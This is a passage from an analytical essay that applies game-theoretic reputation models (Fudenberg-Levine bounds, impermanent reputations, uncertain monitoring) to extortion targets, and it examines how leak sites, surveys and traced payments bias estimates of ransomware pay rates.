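Observers usually consider more than one alternative rule. Agrawal and colleagues show that with many rival rules, the one closest to the truth in relative entropy determines how many cases the observer needs. For the threatener with an attack cost of 0.5, the relevant rivals to a premium of 6 are all the premiums too small to deter it. The largest of these is about 5.5, and a firm with that premium pays 25% of demands of 2. Distinguishing that rate from the 20% paid by a firm with a premium of 6 takes 428 cases. For rules that are close, halving the difference between their pay rates roughly quadruples the number of cases needed.

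The table gives the number of cases needed for 20-to-1 evidence, rounded up, when each demand is 2. The last column assumes that the observer receives a wrong report of one in five outcomes, for both payments and refusals.

| True rule | Rival rule | Relative entropy per case | Cases, accurate reports | Cases, a fifth of reports wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never pays | Pays 40% (k = 4) | 0.511 | 6 | 24 |
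| Never pays | Pays 20% (k = 6) | 0.223 | 14 | 84 |
| Pays 20% (k = 6) | Pays 40% (k = 4) | 0.092 | 33 | 100 |
| Pays 20% (k = 6) | Pays 25% (k = 5.5) | 0.007 | 428 | 1,494 |

Errors of this kind pull every reported pay rate towards one half. A firm that never pays appears to pay 20% of the time, and firms that pay 20% and 40% of the time appear to pay 32% and 44%. The reported rates are closer together than the true ones, so each report is weaker evidence. The last column assumes that the observer knows how common errors are and allows for them. An observer who took the reports at face value would think the firm that never pays was paying a fifth of its attackers, and would become more confident of this after seeing more cases.

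If reports are accurate, one payment refutes the never-pay rule, just as one act of sharing destroys the chain's reputation in Kreps and Wilson's model. No single outcome can refute a conditional rule. For example, one case can at most halve the odds that a firm's premium is 6 rather than 4, or raise them by a third. The same limit means that a firm claiming to follow a conditional rule gets little credit for one good case.

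The never-pay rule is hard to confirm, even though it is easy to refute. A firm that pays one demand in a hundred looks almost exactly like one that never pays, and an observer would need to see 299 refusals in a row to favour "never" over "one in a hundred" by 20 to 1.

A single reported payment no longer rules out a policy of never paying when reports can be false. If a fifth of reports are wrong, the probability of a reported payment is 0.2 for a firm that never pays and 0.44 for one that pays 40% of the time. The report raises the odds of the second policy over the first by a factor of 2.2, so after a long record of refusals, an observer can still reasonably conclude that the firm never pays.

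### How long observers can go on predicting badly

Sometimes a target only needs outsiders to predict its responses well enough to leave it alone, even if they can't identify its rule. Game theorists have worked out how many times outsiders can fail to predict this well, assuming they give some probability, however small, to the target being a commitment type (one that always follows a fixed rule) and the target behaves exactly as that type would.

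The standard illustration is what Mailath and Samuelson call the product-choice game. In each period a firm chooses high or low effort, and a new customer chooses a customized or a standardized product. The customer wants the customized product only if the probability of high effort is at least one half. High effort earns the firm 2 if the customer chooses the customized product and nothing otherwise. Low effort earns the firm 1 if the customer expects low effort.

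Suppose customers think there is a 1% chance that a firm is a committed type, which always exerts high effort, and the firm decides to imitate that type. Each time customers see high effort after giving it a probability of 50% or less, Bayes' rule at least doubles the probability they give to the committed type. Six doublings would raise that probability to 64%, and a seventh would take it above 100%, so this can happen at most six times. More generally, Manea (2016) proves in *Reputation*, a set of lecture slides, that if the committed type starts with probability μ, observers can give its action a probability of π or less in at most ln μ/ln π periods. The result comes from Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*.

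This doubling argument works only for a type that always takes the same action and whose actions are fully observed. A type that mixes its actions will sometimes do what observers thought more likely of an ordinary player, and they will then assign that type a lower probability. Fudenberg and Levine (1992), in *Maintaining a Reputation when Strategies are Imperfectly Observed*, used harder mathematics to extend the theory to mixed or imperfectly observed actions. Gossner (2011), in *Simple bounds on the value of a reputation*, gave a shorter argument using relative entropy, which Mailath and Samuelson set out in three steps.

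Let P* be the probability that the commitment type would produce a particular whole record of outcomes. Observers who give that type a prior probability of μ must assign the record a probability P of at least μP*, because the type alone contributes that much. Mailath and Samuelson call this a "grain of truth" in the observers' beliefs.

Second, P*/P is therefore at most 1/μ, so its logarithm is at most −ln μ. The relative entropy between the two probabilities is the average of that logarithm over the records the type produces, so it is also at most −ln μ.

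Third, relative entropy obeys a chain rule. The error in predicting a whole record is the sum of the expected errors in predicting each outcome from the ones before it. If p* is the true distribution of an outcome when the player acts like the commitment type, and pₜ is what observers forecast in period t, then

Σ E[d(p*‖pₜ)] ≤ −ln μ,

where the sum runs over all periods.

The bound holds however long the game lasts and whatever other types observers consider possible. At a prior of 1%, their expected total error is at most 4.6. Dividing 4.6 by the smallest error that would make them respond wrongly gives the maximum number of badly predicted periods the player should expect.

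In the product-choice game, customers respond wrongly if they put the probability of high effort at one half or less. A forecast of one half has an error of ln 2, or 0.69, against a type that always exerts high effort, but only 0.057 against a type that does so two thirds of the time. If customers also see effort imperfectly, through a signal that is right two thirds of the time, they get good signals 5/9 of the time from this second type and half the time from a firm that exerts high effort half the time. The error then drops to 0.006. The bound therefore allows 6 badly predicted periods in the first case, about 81 in the second and about 744 in the third.

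A threatened firm that wants to be known for a conditional rule is in a position like the second. Suppose threateners always demand 2 and an attack costs them 0.5, so they stay away only if they expect to be paid less than 25% of the time. If they assign a 1% probability to the firm being a type that never pays, and it never pays, threateners who misjudge it can make at most 16 attacks. If they instead assign the 1% to a type with a premium of 6, and the firm behaves like that type, the upper bound is about 658 attacks.

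That is a worst case, because it covers any mixture of rival types, including some with pay rates just above 25%. If the only alternative were a premium of 4, threateners would have to become at least 75% sure of the larger premium, which would take about 62 attacks at 0.092 per case. If there are several plausible rivals, the firm can expect a number between 62 and the worst case. Even 62 attacks is about four times the maximum for the firm that never pays.

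Levine and Fudenberg warn that the theorem must be modified when players move in turn, because observers may then be unable to tell different strategies apart. Mailath and Samuelson give the example of a shop whose customers decide whether to buy before it chooses its effort. Customers who expect low effort don't buy, so they never find out that they were wrong, and the shop may never earn anything. Extortion is more favourable to the player building a reputation. Threateners who underestimate a target attack it, and its response adds a case to its record. Those who stay away learn nothing, but they are doing what the target wants.

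### Who can afford the wait

Mailath and Samuelson remark that the delay may be long but does not matter to a sufficiently patient player. The number of bad periods depends on μ and on the game, and it stays the same as the player becomes more patient. Let δ be the value today of one unit of payoff in the next period. Manea's version of the theorem guarantees the player at least

δⁿ × (payoff with the reputation) + (1 − δⁿ) × (worst payoff without it),

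where n is the greatest possible number of bad periods. In the product-choice game with a type that always exerts high effort, n is 6, the payoff with the reputation is 2 and the worst payoff is 0. A firm with δ at 0.99 is sure of at least 1.88, compared with the 1 it would earn if customers always expected low effort.

A player's patience, in this sense, depends on how often it plays. Suppose the interest rate is 5% a year and the firm has one case every two and a half years. Then δ is about 0.89, and six bad cases take 15 years. The guarantee falls to 0.96, which is less than the firm would have earned without trying. Eighty-one cases would take two centuries. A payment company that received a demand every day would face 744 in about two years.

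Four cases are also too few for ordinary inference. The most favourable record, four refusals out of four, supports "never pays" over "pays 40%" by 7.7 to 1, and a premium of 6 over a premium of 4 by 3.2 to 1. As in the earlier example, three refusals and a payment leave the two premiums almost equally likely. A target with so few cases can follow its conditional rule perfectly for ten years and barely change what threateners believe about it.

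Patience also helps a target less when outsiders can learn about it from other sources. Dilmé and Kolb return to the chain store problem and add a public signal at the end of every period that gives some evidence of whether the chain is tough, regardless of what it just did. A leaked budget or an insurer's report might give similar evidence about an extortion target. If the chain is ordinary, these signals erode its reputation at an average rate equal to their relative entropy, and Wald's equation gives the expected time until competitors start to enter.

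This limits how costly a fight can be if the chain is to keep everyone out. For an extremely patient chain, the limit is the value of one period without entry, multiplied by that expected time minus one. If a competitor would gain as much from an easy entry as it would lose from a fight, and the signals have a relative entropy of 0.01 per period, the chain can deter everyone even when a fight costs 68 times as much as a quiet period is worth. At 0.1 per period, the formula guarantees this only for fights that cost up to about 6 times as much as a quiet period is worth. Above the limit, a chain with a weak initial reputation faces entry from the start, even if it cares about the distant future almost as much as about today.

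### Pooling evidence across targets

Since one target's record is usually short, an observer may combine it with the records of similar targets. A hundred firms with four cases each provide 400 cases. If the firms pay 40% of the time and the outcomes are independent, the pooled pay rate will usually be within 5 percentage points of the true rate, while the rate from one firm's four cases can easily be wrong by 25 points. But a pooled rate of 40% might come from firms that all pay 40% of the time or from a mixture of firms that always pay and firms that never do.

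Repeated cases help to separate these possibilities. *Learning Populations of Parameters* (Tian, Kong and Valiant, 2017) gives the example of a large number of coins, each flipped twice. If about a quarter landed heads both times and a quarter tails both times, nearly all the coins must be close to fair, because a mixture of biased coins would have produced more matching pairs. An observer who knows this should not conclude that a coin is biased because it landed heads twice. The results for the other coins are a reason to move the estimate for that coin towards the average, which statisticians call shrinkage.

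Tian and colleagues also show that with t cases per unit, pooling can recover only the first t moments of the distribution of rates, no matter how many units there are. The first moment is the average, the second adds the spread, and later ones describe the shape in more detail.

Two cases per firm can be too few to show whether an industry has any firms that never pay, even with data on a million firms. In one invented industry, half the firms pay 20% of demands and half pay 60%. In another, a fifth of the firms never pay and the rest pay half the time. Both industries have an average pay rate of 40% and the same spread. After two cases per firm, 20% of firms in each industry have paid twice, 40% have paid once and 40% have refused twice. A firm that has refused twice has an even chance of being one that never pays in the second industry, and no chance in the first. Its chance of paying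 next time differs much less, at 28% in the first industry and 25% in the second.

Economists face the same problem when they study hiring. In a correspondence experiment, researchers send fictitious applications to real vacancies under names that suggest different races or sexes, and record which applicants the employers call back. This produces a few yes-or-no outcomes for each of thousands of employers. Kline and Walters (2019) used such data in *Audits as Evidence* to estimate how likely individual employers were to be discriminating.

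Kline and Walters give the example of an employer that received two applications with distinctively white names and two with distinctively black names, and called back only the two white applicants. If race made no difference, both callbacks would go to the white applicants one time in six, so this result alone is weak evidence of discrimination. Results from other employers strengthen it. Of the employers that called back two applicants, 34% called back only the two white ones, and Kline and Walters estimated that at most 56% were not discriminating. By Bayes' rule, the probability that this employer was not discriminating is at most 1/6 × 0.56/0.34, or 27%.

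In an experiment where they estimated that 17% of employers discriminated by race, a larger sample of ten applications per job would have let a regulator identify only 7% to 10% of the discriminators while wrongly accusing fewer than 0.2% of the other employers.

Pooled estimates about individuals can also look more precise than they are. Using data from Mexico City, Kline and Walters estimated that an employer who called back one woman and no men had at least a 74% chance of discriminating against men. Gu, Ignatiadis and Shaikh (2025), in *Reasonable uncertainty*, allowed for sampling error in the pooled data and found that the lower limit, at 95% confidence, was 2%. For employers who called back four women and no men, the original estimate was 97% and the limit was still 88%. The pool was the same in both cases, so the difference came from how much evidence each employer's own record provided.

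Observers of extortion have a harder task than these researchers, who could choose how many applications to send and assign the names at random. The observers also have to decide which targets are similar enough to pool. A hospital and a law firm may have the same premium but very different losses, so pooling them would give a misleading forecast for either.

If threateners do rely on a pool, each target has less reason to refuse. In a pool of 400 cases, one target refusing instead of paying lowers the pay rate by only a quarter of a percentage point, and every firm in the pool shares the benefit.

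## How a reputation fades or fails when the record is unreliable

The case counts so far depend on the target keeping to its rule while observers watch, and on observers knowing how often reports are wrong. But a target may break its rule when nobody is likely to notice, and observers may misunderstand how its behaviour produces the reports they see. Game theorists have proved theorems about both problems, usually illustrated with a firm and its customers. The extortion examples apply the same reasoning to invented targets, for which nobody has proved the theorems.

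### Why a reputation wears out

Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, return to the product-choice game, where the firm always earns 1 more from low effort than from high effort. It earns 3 instead of 2 if the customer buys the customized product, and 1 instead of 0 if not. Customers see only a signal that is good more often when effort is high. They think the firm may be a committed type that always exerts high effort, but it is an ordinary firm that maximizes its profit.

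A patient ordinary firm can profit for a long time from customers' belief that it may be committed to a fixed behaviour. But Cripps and colleagues prove that in every equilibrium, however patient the firm is, the probability that customers give to the committed type eventually falls to zero. The theorem requires that every signal be possible after every action, and that customers be able to identify any fixed behaviour from the frequencies of enough signals. It also requires that customers have a single best response to the committed behaviour, and that an ordinary firm facing that response prefer to behave differently.

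The proof starts from the assumption that customers never become convinced that the firm is not the committed type. They receive informative signals forever, so they can stay undecided only if they expect both types to behave alike from some point on. They must then expect high effort from either type, and they buy the customized product whatever the latest signal was. The firm eventually learns that their purchases no longer depend on the signals. Low effort then doesn't reduce its sales, so it slacks, and customers who understand its incentives expect it to slack. This contradicts their expectation that both types will behave alike, so the assumption is false.

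A lapse may do little damage to a firm's reputation. In an extortion example, threateners always demand 2 from a firm and are 95% sure that it is committed to a premium of 6, which means it refuses to pay unless its loss would exceed 8. They give the other 5% to an ordinary firm that mostly follows the same rule. When its loss would be between 2 and 8, paying is cheaper than refusing, and the ordinary firm pays one time in ten. The committed firm pays 20% of demands and the ordinary firm pays 26%. Seeing a payment therefore lowers the threateners' confidence only from 95% to 93.6%, so an ordinary firm that pays 2 to avoid a loss of 7 saves 5 and loses little reputation.

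The lapses add up slowly. If the imitator keeps giving in at that rate, threateners will need about 560 cases to go from 95% sure that it is committed to 95% sure that it is not. A payment company that receives a demand every day would reach that point in a year and a half. A firm with one case every two and a half years would take 1,400 years, so for most targets this fading is a much smaller problem than having too few cases to build a reputation.

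A target that always refuses can keep its reputation from fading if reports are accurate, because a single payment would expose it and so it has a strong reason never to pay. But even a complete and accurate list of payments would not stop a conditional target's reputation from fading, because threateners who cannot see its losses will think it mixes its actions. Cripps and colleagues note that if the committed type mixes its actions, their theorem holds even when customers see every action, because each action is then only a noisy sign of the type.

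Complete deterrence is one thing that could stop a reputation from fading. The theorem applies only if signals are informative whatever the opponents do, but a threatener who stays away produces no signal, so the target's reputation would stay where it was. It would fade only through threats that were made anyway.

The other is a rule that the target wants to follow anyway. In Cripps and colleagues' game, a firm can keep a permanent reputation for working exactly half the time. Customers are then indifferent between the two products, so they can buy the customized one more often after a good signal than after a bad one. This gives a patient firm a reason to keep working half the time. The equivalent for firm A's losses is a premium of 5.5, which leaves a threatener whose attack costs 0.5 indifferent about demanding 2. The premium would be in the firm's interest if each payment led to later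 threats that cost it 5.5. An average threat costs it about 3.3, so each payment would have to attract between one and two extra threats.

### Early profits and late observers

This theorem is consistent with Fudenberg and Levine's guarantee for patient players because the two results cover different periods. The guarantee concerns the player's average payoff as calculated at the start. It fixes the observers' initial belief and then requires the player to be patient enough. Cripps and colleagues fix the player's patience and follow the observers' belief into the distant future. As that belief falls, the player needs more patience to benefit from it, and eventually doesn't have enough.

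In an example from Mailath and Samuelson, an ordinary firm would earn only 1 if customers knew it was ordinary. A small chance that it is committed guarantees a sufficiently patient firm at least 1.75 on average. Yet the same game has an equilibrium in which the firm almost certainly ends up exerting low effort in every period. A lucky run of good signals can revive its reputation for a while, but the chance of such a run shrinks towards zero over time.

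The firm itself may not care, because it heavily discounts anything so far in the future, but people who arrive late do. Cripps and colleagues observe that an analyst often starts observing a relationship already under way and can't tell how old it is. Similarly, a threatener who finds a long record of refusals can't tell whether the target is still building its reputation or already using it up.

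### New management and short memories

Cripps and colleagues suggest that a model of lasting reputations needs some process that keeps renewing the observers' uncertainty. *Impermanent types and permanent reputations* (Ekmekci, Gossner and Wilson, 2012) provides one. A new long-run player occasionally replaces the old one without observers seeing the change. Ekmekci and colleagues derive minimum payoffs for the player at the start and after any history that can occur. If observers consider enough types possible, both minimums approach the best commitment payoff as the player becomes more patient and replacements become rarer, under conditions on how fast each happens. In the paper's model, these conditions hold when the players meet very frequently.

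For a threatened firm, the replacement might be a new board. If there is a 1% chance that a new board takes over between cases, and one new board in ten is committed to refusing, threateners can never put the probability of a committed board below one in a thousand. Because that probability never reaches zero, a firm that has lost its reputation can always begin to rebuild it.

The same turnover also weakens a good reputation, because threateners who trusted the old board's resolve can't assume the new board shares it. A board that faced a case every day would handle hundreds before it was replaced, but when cases come every two and a half years, much of the record might consist of decisions by people who have left.

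Observers with short memories can have a similar effect. In *Reputation Effects under Short Memories*, Pei (2023) assumes that each customer sees only how often a seller took each action in the last K periods. Customers don't know the order of those actions or how long the game has lasted. They think the seller may be a committed type that always works hard. In Pei's main example, a seller whose customer trusts it earns 1 by working hard and a little more by slacking. Without that trust, the seller loses money by working hard and earns nothing by slacking. Effort also costs the seller less when customers trust it.

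Pei proves that a patient seller can secure a payoff of about 1 in every equilibrium, even if customers remember only one action. The proof relies on the fact that, under its best strategy, the seller abandons a clean record at most once in the whole game. Rebuilding a spoiled record means working while customers are distrustful, when effort reduces the seller's payoff more. A seller willing to do that would not have spoiled a clean record earlier, when effort reduced its payoff less. A customer who sees a clean record therefore thinks it very unlikely that the seller will abandon it in this period, and so trusts the seller. The result also holds at any later point, so the seller can always recover its reputation by working for K periods.

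This depends on effort costing the seller less when customers are trusting. Mailath and Samuelson describe models with other payoffs, by Liu and by Liu and Skrzypacz, in which the seller builds a clean record, exploits it immediately and starts again. They also describe a model by Ekmekci in which a rating agency sees all the signals but publishes only its latest rating. Customers therefore never collect enough evidence to identify an ordinary firm, and in one equilibrium a patient firm keeps its reputation permanently.

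Pei also finds that a longer customer memory can weaken discipline on sellers. If customers see the last K periods and a seller slacks once every K periods, they always see one lapse, so they know that the seller is not the committed type. But they put the chance that it will slack this time at only about 1/K. When K is large, they keep buying and the seller keeps to this pattern.

In an extortion version, threateners remember a target's last K cases and see one payment among them, so they expect a demand of 2 to succeed with probability 1/K. If an attack costs 0.5, they attack when K is 3, because they expect to collect 0.67, but stay away when K is 10, because they expect to collect only 0.2. A target whose last ten cases are remembered could therefore pay once in every ten without attracting more threats.

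However, Pei's theorem would not apply directly to threats. Its committed type always takes the same action, so it resembles an always-refuse policy more than a conditional one. The results also allow for only a little noise in what customers see. Refusing harms a target less when threateners stay away, as the theorem requires, but then nobody sees the target refuse.

### When one record has two meanings

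*Reputation building under uncertain monitoring* (Deb and Ishii, 2025) presents a model in which the long-run player knows how its actions produce signals but its opponents do not. The paper introduces the model with the example of a firm that sells environmentally friendly products with an eco-label. Some eco-labels certify strict standards and others are worthless, and customers often can't tell which kind they are seeing.

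In the simplest example, a firm either cooperates or defects, and customers decide whether to buy. The world is in one of two states, and only the firm knows which. In the bad state, customers want to buy if the firm cooperates with probability at least two thirds, and cooperation produces a good signal three quarters of the time. In the good state, customers never want to buy, and even defection produces a good signal three quarters of the time. Customers also think the firm may be a committed type that always cooperates.

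If everyone knew that the state was bad, a patient firm could earn nearly 1 by imitating the committed type. When customers are unsure of the state, there is an equilibrium in which the ordinary firm always defects, nobody ever buys and the firm earns 0, however patient it is. A firm that began to cooperate in the bad state would produce good signals three quarters of the time. An ordinary firm that defects in the good state would produce them equally often, so no number of signals would change the odds between these two explanations. If customers initially think the two states are equally likely, this equilibrium exists whenever the initial probability of the committed type is below 40%.

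Hidden payments could put a threatened firm in the same position. Threateners always demand 2 from a firm with a premium of 6, and all its payments become public. Observers see a payment in 20% of cases, the same rate they would see from a firm with a premium of 4 that hides half of its payments. Threateners who consider only these two explanations cannot tell from the record which is true. If an attack costs them 0.5, they attack whenever they think the second explanation is more than 25% likely. The firm with the larger premium cannot remove their suspicion by refusing, because an apparent refusal is equally likely under both explanations.

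The firm needs another action that lets customers tell the explanations apart. Deb and Ishii extend their example with an action that costs the firm 10 and reveals the state. The equilibrium with no sales survives this change alone, but it disappears once customers think the firm might be a type that takes the revealing action in the first period and cooperates from then on. A patient firm can then imitate that type, pay the cost once and earn nearly 1 afterwards.

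When signals are noisy, customers who are almost sure of the state can lose their confidence after a run of misleading signals, whatever actions the firm has taken. Deb and Ishii therefore construct committed types that keep alternating between signalling actions and the behaviour they want customers to expect. Each round starts with as many signalling periods as there are possible states. The expected behaviour then lasts one period in the first round and one period longer in each later round. With two states, signalling takes up 200 of the 5,250 periods in the first hundred rounds, or about 4%, and its share keeps falling.

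They prove that a sufficiently patient player then gets at least about its best commitment payoff in every state and every equilibrium. The result requires observers to give the alternating types some probability. In each state, observers must also be able to distinguish the player's preferred behaviour, or something close to it, from its other behaviour. For any two states, the player must have some action in the first whose signals it could not reproduce in the second.

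Deb and Ishii show that simpler types do not generally work. In one variant, where every committed type behaves the same way in all periods, the firm gets 0 in one equilibrium, although its best commitment payoff is 4/3. Types that signal for a limited time and then stop can also fail.

The firm with the public payments might signal by letting outsiders check its accounts for hidden payments. It would have to repeat the checks if each one gave imperfect evidence. Threateners would also have to think beforehand that a firm committed to such a routine might exist, which is a demanding assumption when the routine is a schedule of slowly lengthening rounds. Mailath and Samuelson raise the same concern about elaborate committed types in other reputation models and call for a better account of which types are likely.

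### When observers expect too much

The customers in Deb and Ishii's model are uncertain, but they consider the true state possible. Vong studies customers who rule out the true process, although their beliefs about it are only very slightly wrong. In the product-choice example, high effort produces a good signal with probability p, and low effort produces one with a smaller probability q.

If customers know that the firm is ordinary, its equilibrium payoff is at most

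max(1, 2 − (1 − p)/(p − q)).

The firm earns 1 from low effort when customers expect nothing better. To earn more, it must give customers a reason to buy the customized product, and they must punish it after bad signals, or it would slack. Slacking earns the firm an extra 1 and makes a bad signal more likely by p − q, so each bad signal must cost it at least 1/(p − q) in later profits. But bad signals also occur with probability 1 − p when the firm works hard, so the punishments lower its average profit per period by at least (1 − p)/(p − q) from the 2 it would otherwise earn. If p is 0.8 and q is 0.2, the firm can earn at most about 1.67. If p is 0.7 and q is 0.4, it can earn at most 1, the same as if customers always expected low effort.

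In the standard reputation model, a small probability that the firm is committed to high effort raises a patient firm's payoff to nearly 2. Vong changes only what customers believe about a committed firm. They understand how an ordinary firm's effort produces signals, but they believe a committed firm would get good signals with probability p + ε, perhaps because they think real commitment involves exceptional quality control. Vong proves that this removes the whole benefit of reputation for a patient firm in every equilibrium, even as ε shrinks towards zero, so the upper limit on the firm's payoff is again the formula above.

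A reputation for commitment fades because no firm can produce good signals at the rate customers expect from a committed one. An ordinary firm's true rate lies between q and p, whatever mix of high and low effort it chooses. In equilibrium, customers expect that rate from an ordinary firm, but the rate they expect from a committed firm is always too high. The evidence therefore counts against commitment on average in every period, even when the firm acts exactly as a committed firm would. Once customers have almost ruled out commitment, they treat the firm as an ordinary one.

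A reputation can take a very long time to fade. When p is 0.8, the error ε is 0.05, and the firm always works hard, the odds of commitment fall by a factor of 20 in about 330 periods. When ε is 0.01, the same fall takes about 9,300 periods. Vong lets the firm become extremely patient before letting the error shrink, which is appropriate for testing a theorem about patient players. But a target that expects a few dozen threats would not notice an error of one percentage point.

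The general theorem applies even if customers are unsure of their mistaken view. They need only give some probability to models in which an ordinary firm fits every possible pattern of true signals better than a committed firm does under any model they consider. But if they consider even one model in which a committed firm would produce signals that the real firm can reproduce, a patient firm keeps the benefit of a reputation for the behaviour that reproduces them.

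Vong illustrates this with a firm whose committed type works slightly more than half the time. This is the most profitable reputation in the game, worth up to 2.5, because customers still buy the customized product and the firm often saves the cost of effort. If the committed type works 55% of the time, with p at 0.8, q at 0.2 and the same mistaken belief that its effort succeeds with probability 0.81, customers expect good signals from it 53.55% of the time. An ordinary firm can match that rate by working 55.9% of the time, so the mistake reduces its payoff by almost nothing.

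If the reasoning carries over to threatened firms, a conditional policy gives them room to adjust how often they refuse in both directions, which an always-refuse policy does not. When a fifth of reports are wrong, observers see refusals in 80% of the cases of a firm that never pays. Threateners might believe that a firm truly committed to refusing would show 81%, because it would correct some false reports. They would then gradually attribute the firm's refusals to good backups rather than commitment, and the firm could not respond by refusing more, since it already refuses every demand. A firm with a premium of 6 that faces demands of 2 shows refusals in 68% of cases. If threateners expected 69% from a firm committed to that premium, it could raise its premium to about 6.2 to match their expectation.

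That room helps only if the mistake concerns something the firm controls. In another of Vong's examples, a third signal, like a missing review, is uninformative because it occurs equally often whatever the firm does. If customers wrongly believe that a committed firm would produce slightly more of these signals, the firm can't match their expectations with any mix of effort, and it loses its reputation here too. Threateners could make the same mistake about cases whose outcome never becomes known.

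Some mistakes by observers help the player they are judging. Mailath and Samuelson describe a model by Jehiel and Samuelson in which customers wrongly assume that an ordinary firm chooses its effort at random with fixed odds. A patient firm works hard until customers are willing to buy its customized product. It then slacks whenever its record is good enough that customers would still buy after another lapse, and works hard otherwise. If threateners made the same assumption about a target, it could refuse until they gave up on it, then pay whenever one more payment would not make threats seem worthwhile again.

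In Vong's model, a patient firm still benefits fully from its reputation when customers are uncertain how signals arise, provided they consider the true process possible, whereas in Deb and Ishii's model it may not. Vong attributes the difference to what the customers need to know. Vong's customers care only about their own choice and the signal itself, so once they predict the signals correctly, they respond as the firm would like. Deb and Ishii's customers can predict every signal correctly and still respond badly, because the same signals can come from good behaviour in one state and bad behaviour in another.

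When the record shows every payment, threateners resemble Vong's customers, because they only need to predict whether the next demand will succeed. When targets can hide payments, threateners are closer to Deb and Ishii's customers, because they see reports but profit only from actual payments. A regulator who wants to reward firms for holding out, rather than for having good backups, is in the same position as Deb and Ishii's customers even with a complete record of payments, because the record doesn't show why a firm didn't pay.

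## What ransomware data show and hide about who pays

Outsiders often cannot find out whether a ransomware victim paid. The victim and the attackers know, and so do any negotiators, insurers and police the victim called in. Everyone else has to rely on sources such as the attackers' own websites, cryptocurrency records, the caseloads of firms that help victims, surveys, police files and leaked chats. All of these leave out some targets, and whether a target is included often depends on whether it paid.

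The threats differ too. Some attackers encrypt a victim's files and sell the key. Others copy the files and threaten to publish them, and many do both.

### Leak sites and the missing payers

Many ransomware groups run leak sites, where they name victims and publish stolen data. They list victims to pressure those that are stalling and punish those that have refused, so a victim that pays quickly may never appear. Trent (2026), in *Ransomware Payments and Insurance Have Created a Market That Will Not Stop*, writes that attackers understand that a payment can stay private, while a refusal is more likely to become public.

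Suppose attackers threaten 100 firms and 40 of them pay. If the attackers' sites list 70% of the firms that refuse and 5% of those that pay, they list 42 refusers and 2 payers. Payers make up 4.5% of the listed firms, about a ninth of their true share of 40%.

The true odds of payment are 40 to 60, and the listing rates multiply them by 0.05/0.70, or 1/14. An observer who knew that factor could undo the bias by multiplying the odds in the list by 14. But the groups do not publish their listing rates, and the estimated pay rate depends heavily on them. If refusers were only five times as likely as payers to appear, the same list would imply a pay rate of 19% instead of 40%.

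A firm's absence from the leak sites is also evidence about whether it paid. Of the 56 firms that the sites do not name, 38 paid. An outsider who reads in the news that one of the 100 firms was attacked, and then cannot find it on a leak site, should put the chance that it paid at about 68%.

The same bias distorts the record of a single target. If firm A received ten demands of 2, it would pay about four and refuse about six, and the sites would typically show four refusals and no payments. A firm with a premium of 6 would refuse about eight, and the sites would show five or six. Both firms would seem never to pay, and outsiders could not tell whether the second had more listings because it refused more often or because more attackers had targeted it.

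Changes in the number of listings are ambiguous for the same reason. SANS's *Are ransomware victims paying less* summarizes a live stream in which a participant suggested that more listings could mean fewer payments. In the example, if only 20 of the 100 firms paid instead of 40, listings would rise 30%, from 44 to 57, with no additional attacks.

A listing on a ransomware group's site does not prove that the victim refused to pay, or even that the attack happened. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, warns of both problems in *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* (2026). Arete, a firm that responds to attacks, told Chainalysis that several groups had reposted old victims or copied names from other groups' sites.

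The *2026 DBIR* (2026), Verizon's annual study of data breaches, compared the number of payments reaching each group's known cryptocurrency wallets with the number of victims the group had named. For the median group, payments equaled about 9% of named victims. In the example of 100 firms, the same calculation would give 40 payments for 44 listings, or 91%, because it also counts payments by firms that the attackers never listed. Verizon concluded that groups may have invented a significant share of the victims they named. Payments to wallets that investigators had not yet linked to a group would also lower the figure.

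### Limits without assumptions

Observers can put limits on a firm's pay rate without knowing why some outcomes are missing. Suppose a firm has faced ten attacks, and outsiders know of three refusals and one payment. If it refused in the other six cases, its pay rate is 10%. If it paid in all six, its pay rate is 70%. An observer who quotes 25%, the rate in the four known cases, is assuming that the hidden cases resemble the known ones.

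If every demand was for 2, a pay rate between 10% and 70% is consistent with both a premium of 6, which gives a rate of 20%, and a premium of 4, which gives 40%. A threatener whose attack costs 0.5 profits only if the pay rate is above 25%, so they can't tell from this range whether to attack.

A longer record with the same gaps would not narrow the range. With 1,000 attacks, 300 known refusals and 100 known payments, it is still 10% to 70%. To narrow it, the observer has to find out what happened in the hidden cases or make an assumption about them. If hidden cases ended in payment at least as often as known ones, which is plausible when the known cases come from leak sites, the range narrows to between 25% and 70%.

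Leak sites mostly reveal refusals, which lower the upper limit of the range, while traced or reported payments raise the lower limit. Calculating either limit also requires knowing that there were ten attacks. If the firm can keep an attack secret altogether, the true rate may lie outside the range.

### Four pay rates for one crime

Published pay rates differ widely. Coveware, which negotiates with attackers for victims and helps victims recover, reported in *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) that victims resolved nearly 80% of incidents in the third quarter of 2026 without paying. But the security company Proofpoint (2026) surveyed security professionals and found that 54% of the organizations affected by ransomware had paid.

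| Source | What it counts | Period | Share that paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coveware | Its own clients' cases | July to September 2026 | Just over 20% |
| Chainalysis | Traced payments, set against victims that attackers claimed | 2025 | 28% |
| Verizon | 400 cases from many contributors | November 2024 to October 2025 | 31% |
| Proofpoint | Organizations whose security staff reported an attack | Survey in March and April 2026 | 54% |

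The periods differ, but the choice of cases probably explains more of the spread. Coveware's clients are organizations that sought expert help. Firms that quickly restored their files or quietly paid a small ransom may never have called. Coveware also tells victims that nobody can verify a promise to delete stolen data, so its low pay rate may partly reflect its own advice.

The caseload is also small. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) gives percentages by industry and company size for the second quarter of 2026, all consistent with a total of 99 cases. With 99 cases and a pay rate of 20%, the margin of sampling error is about 8 percentage points either way. The overall pay rate hit a record low that quarter and rose slightly in the next, which Coveware treats as ordinary variation.

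A pay rate can also fall because the mix of threats has changed. Of the Coveware clients who faced a threat to publish stolen data, without encryption, only 15% paid in the second quarter. Suppose that victims always pay 30% of encryption demands and 15% of demands over stolen data alone. If demands over stolen data alone grow from a third of all cases to two thirds, the overall rate falls from 25% to 20%, although no victim has changed its policy. Campaigns that steal data from hundreds of firms through one supplier could have this effect, since Coveware's *Why zero day downstream mass data extortion campaigns are losing their bite* (2026) found that most of their victims did not pay.

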